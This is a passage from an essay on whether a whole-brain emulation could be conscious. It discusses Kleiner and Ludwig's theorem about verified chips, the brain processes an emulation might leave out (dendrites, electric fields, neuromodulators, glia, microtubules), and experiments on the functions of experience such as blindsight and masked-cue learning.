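where V₀ is the starting voltage, R the resistance and C the capacitance. This simple model has no term for temperature. Heating the resistor changes R and so changes how fast the voltage falls, which makes temperature dynamically relevant with respect to the model. But a theory that tracks the resistor's atoms already includes the heat as their motion, and it predicts the voltage correctly. With respect to that finer theory, temperature is not relevant at all. So relevance does not pass down to the lower level here, as the lemma would require. The journal article's extra assumption protects the lemma by excluding such cases, because the simple circuit model and the finer theory disagree about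 the voltage.

If all the reference theories agree with quantum theory, and quantum theory correctly predicts what happens in a brain, then all of them predict it correctly, and experience isn't dynamically relevant at any level. Accepting dynamical relevance in the proof's sense therefore requires believing that quantum theory makes wrong predictions about every conscious system. Interactionist dualists may believe this, and so may people who accept strong emergence, the view that complex systems have fundamental powers that physics does not predict from their parts. Most physicalists don't believe it, even though they think that pain causes behavior such as swearing.

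Kleiner and Ludwig accept part of this point in a reply they added to the journal version. They were answering the worry that views such as biological naturalism, which ties experience to living systems, must treat experience as dynamically relevant. They respond that Definition 1 concerns only how a system changes over time and doesn't cover cases where a physical state simply grounds an experience. A biological naturalist can therefore accept or reject dynamical relevance.

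The definition is also demanding because it applies to every conscious system. A dualist might think that pain affects neurons but that some other experiences, such as a faint awareness of rain, have no physical effects. If a system could have only experiences of the second kind, Definition 1 would be false and the theorem wouldn't apply, even if pain did change what people do.

Existing theories of consciousness don't clearly meet the definition either. Kleiner and Ludwig admit that the mathematics of IIT doesn't, because it calculates an experience from a system's physical description without altering the physical events. They suggest that the mathematics may need revising. Global neuronal workspace theory ties experience to a network of neurons with long-range connections across the brain. Kleiner and Ludwig think this theory does imply dynamical relevance, because a brain with such a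 network works differently from one without it. But a neuroscientist can include those neurons in an ordinary physical model, so the difference doesn't show that experience adds anything to what the model predicts.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) judge whether a part of a system matters by whether interfering with it changes what the other parts do. They apply the same standard to simulated brains. A chip that follows its specification perfectly can still have many states that affect one another. If experience is a pattern of such states, verification doesn't prevent it from having effects. Ma and Kanai mention the theorem only in a footnote and don't decide whether the physical events in a chip's registers have the kind of organisation that experience might require.

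Hoel mentions earlier no-go arguments about AI that rest on causal exclusion, presumably including this one, and notes that people have used similar arguments to deny that human experience has effects. The comparison is apt because, if physics is complete, a brain obeys physical laws as strictly as a chip obeys its specification, and by Definition 1 the brain would not be conscious either. Anyone who accepts dynamical relevance has to say that brains depart from the physics we know.

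### Faulty chips, chance and quantum computers

One objection about the hardware is that verification is never perfect, so experience might act through the remaining errors. Kleiner and Ludwig reply that these errors are probably mostly random, whereas the effects of experience should be systematic.

This is a reasonable reply to the idea that experience works through ordinary faults. But engineers can't test a chip on every program it might run, and nobody has tested one on an emulated human brain. If running such a program produced an experience with new effects, the factory tests would not have revealed them. The claim that the chip would still follow its specification is an extrapolation, and a very safe one if transistors respond only to local physical conditions, but a supporter of strong emergence may question that assumption.

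Another objection is that the theorem seems to imply that no deterministic system can be conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig deny this, saying that a conscious system could follow strict laws as long as those laws included experience. They think a chip can't be conscious because its design makes it follow a formal system that is independent of experience.

The locking matters less to the proof than this suggests. It matters only because it gives us confidence about what the chip will do. If a chip had no error correction but happened to follow its specification, the second verification condition would still hold for that run, and the proof would still work. Kleiner and Ludwig's proof depends on what a system actually does, whereas the clamp paradox in *Does neural computation feel like something?* depends on what a system could have done.

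Future engineers might verify chips designed to behave randomly. Such a chip would have to produce outcomes with specified probabilities, but experience could influence which outcome occurred each time without changing those probabilities. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that this would leave enough room for a systematic effect. If pain made one outcome more common, its frequency over many similar occasions would no longer match the specification. Many programs also generate "random" numbers by a fixed rule, which leaves no room for experience to influence the outcome.

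Quantum computers are harder to assess because engineers have not settled how to verify them. Any method would probably rely on the idea of measurement, which quantum theory leaves vague. Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen have explored the possibility that consciousness causes the collapse of quantum states, the change that physicists associate with measurement. If something like that is true, Kleiner and Ludwig think experience might still affect what a verified quantum computer does. Otherwise, they expect verification to rule out such an effect, as it does in ordinary chips.

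### Two programs for the woman's emulation

Kleiner and Ludwig don't discuss brain emulation, so applying their theorem to the woman's emulation requires inference. Suppose all their assumptions hold, and her pain raised the voltage in certain neurons by an amount no current physical theory predicts.

If the engineers don't know about this and base their program only on standard physics, the chip will run the program correctly, but some model neurons won't fire when hers would have. We should then expect the emulation to behave differently from her whenever the missing spikes would have affected her behavior, unless something else in the model compensates.

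Alternatively, the program might include the effect. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, this takes one additional term:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I + h

Here h is the push from pain. The engineers might add it deliberately, or it might end up in the other parameters during fitting without their noticing. If experience has its own way of changing over time, they could add a variable for that, with a rule for updating it.

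With h in place, the model neurons fire when hers would have, and the emulation swears at the hot pan. But the chip is still following its specification, adding h to the other terms as it would any other number. The theorem therefore still implies that the emulation feels nothing. The engineers can't change this by writing a better program, because verification concerns the chip's instruction set, which is the same for every program.

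So even someone who accepts dynamical relevance can't conclude that an emulation without experience must behave differently, unless experience has an effect that no program could calculate. If the woman's pain affected her neurons in this way, the laboratory could at best approximate the effect, and some differences would remain.

Kleiner and Ludwig also use the theorem to argue that if an AI system says it is conscious, it can't be saying so because it is conscious. If its experience caused the statement, experience would be dynamically relevant, and by the theorem the system would not be conscious. This inference relies on the same narrow sense of making a difference. If pain is a physical process, and the emulation's hardware contains a process of the right kind, the pain could cause the words "I am in pain" while every chip followed its specification.

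The theorem doesn't apply to hardware that nobody has verified in this way. Kleiner and Ludwig suggest that if experience has useful functions, designers who want a machine to benefit from them should consider theories of consciousness when they choose its hardware. If the woman's laboratory used hardware that experience could influence, its engineers could no longer be confident, as they can with a verified chip, that the emulation runs exactly the program they wrote. They would have to judge from the emulation's activity and behaviour whether it was still faithful to her.

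## Which physical processes might an emulation leave out?

A computer chip does only what its program specifies, so the laboratory has to decide which of the processes in the woman's brain to put into the program. It can safely omit the rest only if the brain has the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom described. McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, argues that the brain probably has no level of description that would allow this. He sets three conditions:

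- The description is simple enough for a computer on Earth to run at the speed of a living brain.
- It is self-contained, so the present state of the parts it describes is enough to predict their later states, without any information about smaller parts.
- It captures everything about experience, so that someone who knew exactly how brains and experiences are related could read the experience off it.

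McLean calls a self-contained description "causally closed", but he means a level of description and not physics as a whole.

A network of spiking neurons is simple enough to run, but McLean doubts that it is self-contained. His main example, taken from Cao, is the energy molecule ATP. It carries calcium waves through astrocytes, and these waves alter neural activity. Outside cells it breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons fire less and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Inside neurons it is a source of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that affects how much neurotransmitter cells release and how they respond to it. Modellers could add ATP to the program, but its spread depends on temperature, ion channels and electric fields, so they might have to add those too. A model with enough added to make it self-contained might be too complex to run.

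McLean also thinks there was no evolutionary pressure to keep the mind separate from its machinery. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines, but a brain only runs one mind. Natural selection also builds new mechanisms out of whatever is already there. This is a good reason to expect some entanglement between the two, but it doesn't establish how much. Natural selection favours brains that keep working through a fever or a missed meal, and a brain like that can't be sensitive to every chemical detail.

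In the discussion below the essay, one reader pointed out that no interesting system is perfectly self-contained. His laptop had a wiring fault that affected its behaviour, though nobody would include the fault in an abstract model of a laptop. McLean agreed that self-containment is a matter of degree. Another reader suggested that ATP fluctuations might only be a source of error, and wanted evidence that some omitted mechanism plays a major part in the brain's computation. McLean answered that there are so many candidates that at least one probably matters.

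A commenter with 23 years' experience in computational neuroscience still largely believed that neurons are enough to account for conscious experience. He thought the signals they exchange carry enough information and change fast enough to do so, and that most of the brain's other machinery keeps those signals flowing. He argued that if consciousness depended on every complex interaction, we would lose it whenever our salt balance was off. He expected a rough simulation to have something like an average human experience, but not to reproduce any particular person's exactly.

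That reply is reasonable if the question is whether a simulation could be conscious at all. McLean asked the harder question of whether it could have the same experience as a particular brain. The woman's sister, for example, would not accept an average human being in her place. We have to look at the omitted processes one at a time to find out how much the woman's emulation would lose.

### Dendrites

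Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. A point neuron just adds its inputs together, but real dendrites contain ion channels that can produce local spikes, so inputs that arrive together on one branch can have more effect than the same inputs scattered across several. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) describes how the pyramidal cells of the cortex receive signals from the senses on the branches near the cell body, and feedback from other parts of the brain on the branches at the far end. One set of inputs determines what the cell signals, and another can amplify the signal when that is useful.

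In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues recorded from dendrites in human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They found local spikes that were largest when the input barely reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger. A branch with this property can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a single point neuron can't do. A year later David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of one pyramidal cell. The networks needed five to eight layers, but a single hidden layer was enough once the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model cell.

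These results show that a point neuron is too simple, but they also suggest that an emulation could use several layers of simple neurons to model each real one. The neuroscientist in the discussion of McLean's essay compared active dendrites to extra layers of simple neurons, and Beniaguev and colleagues' networks had almost exactly that structure.

Many models already divide neurons into compartments, although an emulation can meet the minimal criteria without them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million operations a second if it is modelled as a point and 4 million if it has five compartments. At 4 million each, 86 billion neurons would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The largest supercomputers are fast enough for that, but memory and communication between processors would be bigger obstacles. The laboratory would also have to work out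 which channels were on which of the woman's dendrites, and an electron microscope shows little of that.

### Electric fields between neurons

When charged particles flow through a neuron's membrane, they create an electric field in the surrounding fluid. The field slightly changes the voltage of nearby cells, even where no synapse connects them. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling.

*Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* describes an experiment in which Anastassiou and colleagues recorded from up to 12 cortical neurons at once. Electric fields changed the cells' voltage by less than half a millivolt but still influenced when the cells fired, especially if the fields fluctuated fewer than eight times a second. A voltage change that small matters mainly when a cell is already close to its firing threshold.

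Electric fields can also carry a rhythm across a cut in brain tissue. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* reports that after researchers cut a slice of cortex in two, activity on one side still influenced the rhythm on the other. The effect disappeared when they rotated one side, as one would expect if the halves were interacting through electric fields, because a field's effect depends on its direction. Even when the two sides were aligned, their synchrony was imperfect.

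Most models leave this influence out. Shifman and Lewis (2018), in an abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, explain that modellers usually simulate the neurons first and calculate the field afterwards, assuming it is too weak to affect the neurons that produced it. But the field's influence isn't hard to include. Cunha, Corso and colleagues (2022), in *Ephaptic entrainment in hybrid neuronal model*, added it to a neuron model almost as simple as the leaky integrate-and-fire equation.

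More realistic models take more computation. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, solve for the inside of the cell, the membrane and the surrounding fluid together, so that each affects the others. That is practical for small groups of cells but not for a whole human brain. A single simple rule for every cell may not be enough, though, because excitatory pyramidal cells follow both slow and fast fields, while some inhibitory cells mainly follow fast ones, according to *A historical review of ephaptic field research*.

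### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

A typical synapse affects one cell within milliseconds, but the effects of neuromodulators such as serotonin last much longer. Neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, often act similarly. A neuromodulator can switch a cell from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit, without altering any connections.

A wiring map can miss some of the ways neurons signal to each other, as research on the worm *C. elegans* shows. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals spread differently from what models based on the wiring predicted, partly because some of them travelled outside synapses.

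Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, uses neuromodulators and hormones to argue against whole brain emulation. A drug can make someone calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing the brain's wiring. A copy of the wiring therefore leaves out something that affects a person's mental state. Mandelbaum thinks the copy could lack motivation and so never want to do anything. It might not even have beliefs, if beliefs have to work together with desires. A copy of a naturally energetic person's wiring might also be sickly and sluggish.

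Mandelbaum concludes that we have to choose between two views. One is the biological theory of consciousness, which says that experience requires the brain's own electrical and chemical machinery, so an emulation on ordinary computers would have no experience. The other is a form of functionalism in which the important causal roles are below the level of neurons. An emulation could then succeed in principle, but it would need far more detail than a wiring map. If it needed every molecule, the project would be hopeless for the foreseeable future.

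He also reports an argument for the biological theory that doesn't depend on neurochemistry. In one experiment, people briefly see three rows of four letters. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve letters, but if a cue then picks out any one row, they can name three or four letters from that row. Block thinks they consciously see all the letters but can't report them all, which would mean that being conscious of something isn't just being able to report it. Other philosophers doubt that people really see all twelve letters so clearly. Even if Block is right, a functionalist could say that the unreported letters play some other causal role.

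Mandelbaum's argument is strong against the view that wiring is enough, and it also applies to the minimal criteria. But the finer levels on Sandberg and Bostrom's list include chemistry, and modeling a chemical's effect may not require tracking every molecule. A model could store the amount of dopamine in each small region and a rule for how it affects firing, much as a weather forecast uses humidity without tracking every water molecule.

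An emulation without neuromodulators might still have moods and desires. If the laboratory fitted the emulation's neurons to recordings, their parameters would reflect whatever chemicals were present during the recording. The emulation would be more likely to get stuck in one state than to lack moods, and it might respond to a joke and to a death in the family with the same energy.

Current models include few neuromodulators, mainly because the data are missing. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that brains use hundreds of these signals, but researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. Adding the equations would be easy by comparison.

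### Glial cells and gene expression

At least some glial cells process information, though neuroscientists once thought of glia mainly as support for neurons. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming no longer moved them forward. Neurons that release noradrenaline signalled each failure, and calcium built up in glial cells called astrocytes as the failures continued. Eventually the fish stopped trying for a while. When the researchers interfered with the astrocytes, the fish were less likely to give up.

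A model of the fish that contained only neurons would need another way to keep track of failed attempts. That might be easy to add, since one slowly changing number for each group of astrocytes could do it. But this experiment covered only one behaviour in a very small fish. Most brain models leave out glia, and nobody knows how many similar functions glia perform in a human brain.

An emulation might leave out gene expression, which affects neurons slowly. Strong activity can switch on genes in a neuron's nucleus, and the cell then makes proteins that alter its synapses and ion channels. In 1986 Pier Giorgio Montarolo, Eric Kandel and colleagues studied this in neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*. One pulse of serotonin strengthened a synapse for minutes, and five pulses strengthened it for more than a day. Drugs that blocked protein production prevented the long-lasting change but not the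 brief one.

Zanichelli and colleagues do not discuss genes and proteins in detail in their report, and large brain models do not represent them. A modeller might need only a rule that determines which changes at a synapse last, but a mistake in that rule could take days or years to show.

Modelling the chemistry itself would be much more demanding. Storing the amounts of 10,000 kinds of protein in each of 86 billion neurons, at four bytes per amount, would take about 3.4 petabytes, which large computing centres can hold. But the amounts differ between branches of the same neuron, and the program would have to calculate how the proteins react with one another. Biologists don't know most of the reaction rates, and a scan of a dead brain would not reveal them.

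### Quantum effects in microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed a more radical omission. Microtubules are hollow tubes, about 25 nanometres wide, that help cells keep their shape. They consist of a protein called tubulin. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that tubulin can enter a quantum superposition, a combination of two or more states at once, and that each moment of experience occurs when a large superposition collapses into a single state. They call the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, give its formula for when the collapse occurs:

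t = ħ/E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed states. More tubulin means a larger E_G and an earlier collapse. In an early version of the theory, a superposition of about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins collapses after 25 milliseconds, while in a later version one of about 10¹⁵ collapses after a ten-millionth of a second.

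The superposition has to last until then. In warm, wet tissue, molecules constantly collide, and these collisions destroy superpositions, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly this happens. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the cell, and the superposition would last around 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A superposition in a microtubule would last around 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that interest neuroscientists take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so he concluded that we can treat the brain as a classical system.

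Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accepted the result for neurons, which Orch OR doesn't need, but not the one for microtubules. They gave Tegmark's formula as

τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

where τ is how long the superposition lasts, a is the distance to a nearby ion of mass m, T is the temperature, N is the number of elementary charges q in the superposition, s is the distance between the superposed positions, and ε₀ and k are physical constants. Tegmark had assumed that s was at least the width of a microtubule. According to Hagan and colleagues, Orch OR requires a separation only as wide as an atomic nucleus, which is about ten million times smaller. With this and other corrections, they got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They thought that ordered water and gel around the microtubules might extend this to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second.

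Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. They also pointed out that his formula wrongly makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, but their own corrected formula contains the same temperature term, so the objection applies to their estimate too. The longest times also depend on protective effects that nobody has demonstrated in neurons. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) lists two more estimates for microtubules, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. Because the calculations disagree so much, only measurements can settle how long superpositions last. Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, found no study demonstrating long-lived coherence or collapse in neural tissue by the standards physicists apply to quantum devices.

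### Evidence from anaesthesia

If consciousness depends on quantum processes, anaesthetics might work by disrupting them. *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (Li et al., 2018) tested this with xenon, an anaesthetic gas. Xenon's isotopes are almost identical chemically, but only some have nuclear spin, a quantum property. Li and colleagues divided 80 mice into four groups, gave each group a different isotope along with a little isoflurane, another anaesthetic, and measured the dose at which half the mice could no longer turn themselves upright.

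| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Effective dose with isoflurane | Calculated dose of xenon alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15% | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16% | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22% | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23% | 105% |

The isotopes with spin were clearly weaker anaesthetics. Li and colleagues suggested that xenon-129 might take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract its anaesthetic effect. The results are surprising even without that explanation, but they come from one experiment with 20 mice per isotope.

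Other researchers have proposed explanations that don't involve quantum consciousness. In *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, Wang and Ozturk (2026) offer one based on chiral molecules, which differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Many biological molecules are chiral, and electrons with one direction of spin pass through them more easily than electrons with the other. Wang and Ozturk suggest that nuclear spin may similarly affect how much xenon reaches its target, and their model reproduces the difference between the isotopes. They suggest testing part of this idea by comparing how well the isotopes dissolve in oil, and they emphasise that their interpretation depends on whether others can reproduce the original result.

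Tests on microtubules have given mixed results. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats then took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the ability to right themselves under isoflurane. But every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, and rats can become more tolerant of isoflurane with practice. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the delay. Yet in four other rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds over a longer series of sessions.

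A related drug had the opposite effect in mice. *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* compared 12 mice given epothilone D every day for two weeks with 12 given salt water. The treated mice needed less isoflurane, with an effective concentration of 0.75% instead of 0.97%. The rat study used a different drug, species and procedure, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does count against a simple rule that more stable microtubules protect an animal from anaesthesia.

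Anaesthetics affect microtubules in a test tube. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which energy normally travelled 6.6 nanometres along microtubules, but only 5.6 or 5.8 nanometres when an anaesthetic was present. But anaesthetics also reduce signalling through sodium channels, which neurons need to fire, according to Weill Cornell's *Demystifying the Molecular Mechanisms of General Anesthesia*. A drug that silences neurons this way could cause unconsciousness whether or not it affected microtubules.

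### Theories of the electromagnetic field

Some theorists identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden, for example, thinks the field combines information from many neurons and then influences those that are close to firing. The theory appeals partly because the field is unified, as experience seems to be, while neurons are separate cells.

The experiments on ephaptic coupling support the claim that fields influence neurons. A model can reproduce that influence by solving the known equations for electromagnetic fields, as accurately as the available computing power allows. That would reproduce the woman's behaviour, but it would not address the earlier worry that the chip's own field is nothing like a brain's.

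### Three kinds of omission

These processes fall into three classes. Some are easy to add to a model. Others are computable, meaning a program could in principle calculate their effects as accurately as we like, but they would take a huge amount of computation or be very hard to measure. The rest have effects that no program could calculate.

| Process | In current models? | Class |
|---|---|---|
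| Computation in dendrites | In many detailed models, but not in those with point neurons | Easy to add in simplified form, costly to match to one person |
| Electric fields acting on neurons | Rarely | Easy to add in simplified form, costly in full detail |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | A few at most | Easy to add one at a time, costly to measure in full |
| Glial cells | Rarely | Probably easy for known effects, costly if they do much more |
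| Gene expression and protein synthesis | Not in large brain models | Easy to replace with a simple rule, costly in full detail |
| Ordinary quantum effects in microtubules | No | Computable but possibly very costly |
| Collapse as Penrose understands it | No | Not computable |

McLean argues that a brain's program may be too complex for any computer on Earth to run in real time, and he leaves open whether an arbitrarily detailed simulation would be conscious. A laboratory that lacks the computing power to model a process may never build a faithful emulation, but that wouldn't show that one is impossible.

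An emulation could in principle include ordinary quantum effects, because a computer can simulate a quantum system by storing a number for every combination of its parts' states. The storage needed grows exponentially with the number of parts, and 300 parts with two states each have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the brain used large superpositions, simulating them might be infeasible on an ordinary computer, but a quantum computer might be able to do it.

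Randomness isn't a serious obstacle either. No program can predict a truly random event, but the emulation only needs to produce random events with the same probabilities as the woman's brain. Her own brain would match itself only to that extent if she lived the same day twice.

Only a process that no program could calculate or usefully approximate would make emulation on digital computers impossible in principle. Penrose thinks the collapse of quantum superpositions is such a process. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their understanding can't consist in following those rules. Since the known laws of physics are computable, he looks for a noncomputable process in a new theory of quantum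 collapse.

The usual objection is that the mathematicians can be sure of the statement only if they are sure that the rules are consistent. If a person's reasoning followed a very complicated set of rules, that person might have no way of knowing whether the rules were consistent. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't show that human understanding is beyond computation. Even if human understanding is beyond computation, we would still need evidence that microtubules are responsible.

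### Affecting neurons and carrying experience

If researchers prove that one of these processes strongly affects neurons, an emulation should include it or at least reproduce its effects. It doesn't follow that the process has any special connection with experience. People faint within seconds if blood stops reaching the brain, but few would conclude that blood has such a connection.

Ma and Wang distinguish processes that only make consciousness possible from those that help to constitute it. The anaesthesia experiments can't show which role microtubules play. Even if stabilising microtubules had delayed unconsciousness in every study, the reason might have been that microtubules help to constitute experience, or that neurons need them to work normally. Moreover, the researchers inferred unconsciousness from an animal's inability to turn itself upright.

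Ma and Wang also ask supporters of quantum theories for a principle that connects physical events with particular experiences. Even if quantum states in microtubules collapse 40 times a second, we would still want to know why one collapse is part of seeing red and another is part of hearing a violin. But the same question arises for neurons. A certain pattern of spikes accompanies the sight of red, but this doesn't show that the spikes are the experience, or that nothing else in the cell is involved.

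Even in an ideal experiment, a volunteer's report could not show whether a process carries experience. If researchers changed the process but kept all her neurons firing exactly as before, she would say that nothing felt different whether or not her experience had changed, like the subject of Chalmers's switching experiment.

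## What might experience do that a substitute could not?

When the woman touched the hot pan, she probably pulled her hand away before she felt any pain. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, point out that this reflex is innate and finishes before the burning feeling starts. An emulation that felt nothing could therefore pull its hand back in time. If her pain had a function, it probably came later, perhaps by making her reach for an oven glove the next day. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* credits Dennett with the relevant question: once something has become conscious, "then what happens?"

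### Experience as a reason to act

*Consciousness matters* (Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, 2022) proposes that experience motivates people because it has value for whoever has it. A drip can supply all the nutrients a hospital patient needs, but eating a meal has a value of its own, even if the food is bad. People parachute off cliffs for the thrill, despite a risk that evolution should have led them to avoid. Experience may also give people a common measure for decisions. A walk with friends is very different from an evening spent reading, but someone can compare how much they would enjoy each.

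Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry conclude that a being without experience would have no motivation to do anything, but a thought experiment they use counts against this. The philosopher Charles Siewert asked whether people would accept a reward for losing all experience if they stayed functionally identical. Most would refuse, which suggests that they value experience. But anyone who accepted would still work, eat and see friends, so something other than experience would have to drive that behavior.

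Moncoucy and colleagues, who include Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, add an account of how this value evolved. No animal can work out how an action will affect its number of descendants, so pleasure and pain serve as rough guides. Animals can then pursue pleasure for its own sake, as people do when they eat more sugar than is good for them. They grant that an unconscious system could in principle signal value in the same way, but reply that people aim at the experience itself. For example, someone who wants chocolate wants the taste, not the stimulation of certain receptors. That is true of people, but an emulation could store a number for expected pleasure and choose whatever raises it, which would lead it to overeat simulated food too.

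On a rival account, experience helps people combine information from different senses and moments, and so cope with new situations. *What is consciousness and what it is for* lists this among several proposed functions and notes that many authors think consciousness has none. They argue that a mechanism could perform any function one can name, such as comparing values or combining signals, without feeling anything. Experience might then be a by-product of the mechanism, as the redness of blood is a by-product of the molecule that carries oxygen.

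William James objected in 1890 that if feelings did nothing, it would be a strange coincidence that burns hurt and food is pleasant. Natural selection could not have matched such feelings to what harms or helps us. Someone who thinks experience has no function can appeal to a law of nature that ties unpleasant feelings to harmful things, but must then explain why the law pairs them this way.

### Blindsight

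Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part or all of their visual field, but still respond to things there, a condition called blindsight. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues tested a man called TN, who was blind after strokes had destroyed this area on both sides of his brain. When they asked him to walk down a long corridor with obstacles in it, he went round them. But according to Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, TN still needed a guide in everyday life, even after learning what he could do. They infer that without visual experience he was unwilling to find his own way.

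A 2007 experiment by Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey provides similar evidence. Their patient, GY, had to guess whether a pattern had appeared in his blind field and then bet money on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time but placed the larger bet on only about half of his correct answers. His brain had information that could have won him more money, but he failed to use it when betting.

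These patients had lost more than experience, though. The primary visual cortex passes on most of the detail in what we see, and the pathways that bypass it carry much less. If TN's remaining vision was crude, that would be a good reason for him to keep his guide. GY's bets may also reflect caution, since people may not want to risk much on a weak hunch. Some researchers think blindsight is faint conscious vision that patients hesitate to call seeing.

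### Learning from unseen cues

Researchers can hide a picture from a healthy volunteer's awareness by showing it briefly between two meaningless patterns, called masks. *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) reports an experiment that used masks to test whether people can learn which actions are rewarded without seeing the cues. On each trial, one of two symbols appeared, and the participant either pressed a key to approach it or did nothing to avoid it. Approaching one symbol won a token and avoiding it lost one, and the outcomes were reversed for the other symbol. Each participant had 70 learning trials with visible symbols and 70 with masked symbols, with a different pair of symbols for each set.

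After each trial, participants judged whether the symbol was symmetrical and said whether they had any confidence in the answer. Skora and colleagues discarded masked trials on which the answer was both correct and confident. They also excluded 13 of the 38 participants, 12 of them for seeing too many of the masked symbols. They measured learning by

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of rewarding symbols that a participant approached, F is the share of punishing symbols that they approached, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who can't tell the symbols apart scores about 0. Someone who approaches 93% of the rewarding symbols and 7% of the punishing ones scores about 2.9.

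| Stage | Average d′ |
|---|---|
| Learning with visible symbols | 2.90 |
| Learning with masked symbols | 0.03 |
| Responding to masked symbols after learning with visible ones | −0.26 |

The last score was not reliably different from zero. Participants who had just learned what the symbols meant could no longer act on the symbols once the masks hid them.

In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people learned to win money from masked symbols, which suggested that people could learn from cues they didn't see. *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2020) set out a plan to repeat the experiment, and FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. But in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, people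 did learn from arrows that were masked after 30 milliseconds. The effect disappeared when a shape flashed on the other side of the screen and drew their attention away.

Research on fear has similar problems. In a typical experiment, researchers show people a picture or play a sound before a mild shock, then check whether those who never notice the connection still react to the picture or sound. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, found methodological problems in 39 of 41 studies and signs that journals had favoured positive results. They concluded that there was no convincing evidence that people learn to fear a cue without noticing its connection to the shock. Some reflexes may be an exception. According to *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, people sweat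 more at a threatening cue only if they can consciously tell it from a safe one, but their startle reflex does not depend on this.

A mask hides a symbol by disrupting the brain's response to it, so masking experiments don't on their own show that experience makes learning possible. Skora and colleagues suggest that the signal from a masked symbol may never reach the regions that store its value. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, participants' hearts slowed after mistakes when they could see the cues, but not when masks hid them.

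An experiment on habits gives another reason to suspect that masks do more than remove experience. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) trained people over 400 trials to take or refuse ice creams in response to symbols, then changed which ice creams were worth taking. With visible symbols, the 75 participants in the analysis were 86% correct when the old habit still gave the right answer, but only 54% or 67% correct when they had to override it. With masked symbols, the habit had no detectable effect. Psychologists have long assumed that habits can run without awareness, so if masks stop even habits, they may weaken the signal too much for it to guide any choice.

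There is also evidence that people can be motivated by rewards they aren't aware of. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on fish pain, describes former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for doses of morphine too small to feel. In another experiment, people gripped a handle harder for larger sums of money, although the pictures of the money appeared too briefly for them to see. These results count against the idea that people must be conscious of a reward for it to affect their effort. But the participants already knew what the task was and why they were doing it, so conscious goals may still have played a part.

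### Life without pain

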